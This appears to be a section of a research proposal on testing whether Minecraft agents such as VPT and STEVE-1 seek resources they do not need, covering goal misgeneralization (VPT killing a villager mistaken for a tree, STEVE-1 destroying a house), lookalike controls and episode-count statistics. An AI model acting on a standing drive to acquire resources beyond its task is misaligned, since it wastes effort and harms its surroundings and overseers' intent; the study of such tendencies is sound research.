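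Putting trees out of sight shows whether the agent needs to see one before it starts chopping. In VPT, recognising a tree and attacking it are closely connected. Jucys and colleagues took the model's internal response to a picture of a tree, subtracted its response to an empty field, and added three times the difference while VPT played. VPT then punched the air with no tree nearby. When they subtracted the same amount instead, it ignored a tree in front of it. But an agent that sets out to find trees isn't necessarily acquisitive, since human players look for them too and an imitator would copy that. A chest of logs beside the starting point would help distinguish acquisitiveness from imitation, provided the agent knows how chests work.

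Testing whether an agent will gather wood despite a penalty is harder than it looks. The game could take away some health for every log, or move the agent 20 blocks further from the marker. A language model can read about the penalty and a reward-trained agent can learn it, but STEVE-1 can't respond to a penalty it never saw in training. It would keep chopping and appear determined to collect wood. Gathering despite the penalty therefore means little unless the agent has first been shown to avoid the same penalty elsewhere, for example when stepping on a red floor triggers it.

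Lifshitz and colleagues spent about $60 on computing to train STEVE-1, and they have published the weights and the training code. Researchers could train versions in which 0%, 1%, 10% and 50% of the goals needed no resources, five times each with different random seeds. At the original price, the 20 training runs would cost about $1,200, not counting the cost of new recordings of people looking at the sky and standing around.

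The experiment would have to test the retrained agents on goals and wordings they hadn't practised. The robot policies that had learned to stay still when told to "do something" nevertheless completed a task in 66% to 70% of episodes when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. They had learned what a meaningless instruction looks like but not when to refrain from acting. Similarly, a Minecraft agent could learn not to chop when its instruction mentions "sky" but still chop on its way to a marker.

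A clean comparison between reward and imitation needs an agent that never saw human play, so the public versions of VPT aren't enough. Zheng and colleagues tested two of them without instructions, one trained only by imitation and one trained further with rewards. The reward-trained version scored 0.90 for making a crafting table from scratch, against 0.30 for the imitation-only version, and 0.70 against 0.90 on exploration. Reward training clearly changed what VPT does by default, but the reward-trained version had already learned to copy people. Crafter would be an easier place to train an agent without human play, since Park and colleagues' expert there learned from reward alone.

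### A villager that looked like a tree

The villager experiment by Jucys and colleagues shows how easily an observer can misjudge an agent's goal. The researchers knew that vision models often recognise objects by superficial features, so they first looked for villagers standing under leaves. VPT sometimes attacked these villagers, but stopped after they ran away. The researchers then replaced an oak's trunk with a villager and penned it in with four invisible blocks. VPT usually approached the villager, and in roughly 30% of episodes it killed it, which takes about 20 punches.

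They call this goal misgeneralization, and VPT did remain competent, since it walked up to the villager, faced it and kept punching.

The rival explanation is that VPT was trying to gather wood, as usual, and mistook the villager for a tree trunk. Several of the researchers' observations support this. A visualisation of one of the model's image-processing layers showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. In one episode, VPT attacked the villager and then opened its empty inventory, as it normally does after attacking a tree. In a preliminary trial, the researchers blocked every attack that VPT was less than 99% sure about, and it left the villager alone and chopped a real tree. So it may have been less certain about the villager than about ordinary trees. But another analysis found that the model paid slightly more attention to a real tree than to the villager, which suggests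 that it could tell them apart to some degree.

A perceptual error seems the better explanation. VPT's training had rewarded it for collecting wood, and nothing in the episode suggests it had learned a new goal involving villagers. The researchers write that VPT "mistakes" the villager for a tree.

The same problem affects the proposed test, because an agent that hits a tree when told to "look at the sky" may have misjudged what it was looking at. STEVE-1 can make such errors. When Jucys and colleagues told it to "chop trees" in a village, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. The agent clearly had trouble telling trees from buildings, though the episode isn't evidence of unneeded gathering, because the goal called for wood.

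Some of the test worlds should therefore contain tree lookalikes that drop nothing when broken, such as brown pillars topped with leaves. An agent that attacks a pillar as readily as a tree isn't recognising wood reliably. One that seeks wood and can tell the two apart should leave the pillars alone, or at least stop after the first. Because VPT's memory lasts only six seconds, it might return to a pillar it has already attacked, so its first choice between a pillar and a tree is the most informative.

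For language-model agents, researchers can also change how the model reasons. In *AgentSpec*, one agent picked up a ball that it took for an obstacle. Another, prompted to reason in a different format, saw that the ball wasn't its target and turned to search elsewhere. If a small change like this stops the gathering, the agent was more likely making a mistake than acting on a persistent motive.

### How many episodes

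If an agent gathers in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of seeing no gathering in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with seeing none, at the usual 95% level, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Episodes, none with gathering | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Ten episodes per goal, as in the STEVE-1 tests, can therefore rule out only a fairly strong habit. Even combined, the tests found wood broken in one episode out of fifty, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9%. The robot study gives a slightly higher limit of 1.9% for no cases in 200 because it uses a two-sided interval.

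Comparing two conditions can take more episodes. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two gathering rates. To detect a fall from 50% to 20%, about 36 episodes per condition are enough. A fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430, and one from 2% to 1% about 2,300.

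Testing both instructions in the same worlds lets researchers compare them using only the worlds where the results differ. Suppose an agent gathers under "xxx" but not under "look at the sky" in six worlds, and the reverse never happens. If the two instructions had the same effect, a split that lopsided would occur with probability 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. With only five such worlds, the probability would be about 6%, which misses the usual 5% threshold.

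Repeated episodes in one world are less informative than episodes in new worlds, because runs that begin beside the same tree tend to turn out alike. Ten runs in each of 100 worlds make 1,000 episodes, but if the correlation between runs in the same world is 0.2, they are equivalent to only 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 357, independent episodes. If no gathering is seen, the upper limit on its rate then rises from 0.3% to about 0.8%. Some repetition is still useful, because these agents choose actions partly at random. When Jucys and colleagues placed VPT between two identical villagers under leaves about 100 times, it went left in about half the runs, right in about half, and ignored both in a few.

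The whole plan is practical for small agents. Jucys and colleagues report that one VPT episode takes roughly 15 minutes of processor time. Running the four goals and three comparison prompts for 1,000 episodes each would therefore take about 1,750 processor-hours, or a little over a day on a 64-core machine. Large language models need much more computation, so 100 episodes per goal may be more realistic for them. The limit would then be about 3%.

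Testing six explanations under four goals means at least 24 comparisons. At the 5% significance level, about one would look significant by chance, so the researchers should name the most important comparisons beforehand and repeat any surprising result in new worlds.

### Results for and against a standing tendency

If the agent has a standing tendency to acquire resources, it should gather them under all four goals, and much more often than people given the same words. It would stop for resources on its way to the marker and so arrive later. It would keep gathering under strong guidance and with plenty of supplies. If the trees were out of sight, it would look for wood or open the chest, and it would ignore the lookalike pillars. It would also accept a penalty that it avoids in other situations. The behaviour should appear in most training runs and extend to several materials, since a liking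 for wood would explain gathering only logs just as well.

The clearest evidence against a tendency to seek resources would be an agent that gathers wood readily when its goal requires it, but in almost none of 1,000 episodes when its goal doesn't. Frequent unneeded gathering would also count against such a tendency if one of the simpler changes stopped it, such as ending the episode on success or making the instruction slightly stronger. So would an agent taking its usual few logs at the start and then ignoring the rest of the forest, or attacking a brown pillar as readily as an oak. An agent that gathers for any of these reasons would still waste time and damage the scenery, but its designers could fix that without assuming that it wants resources.
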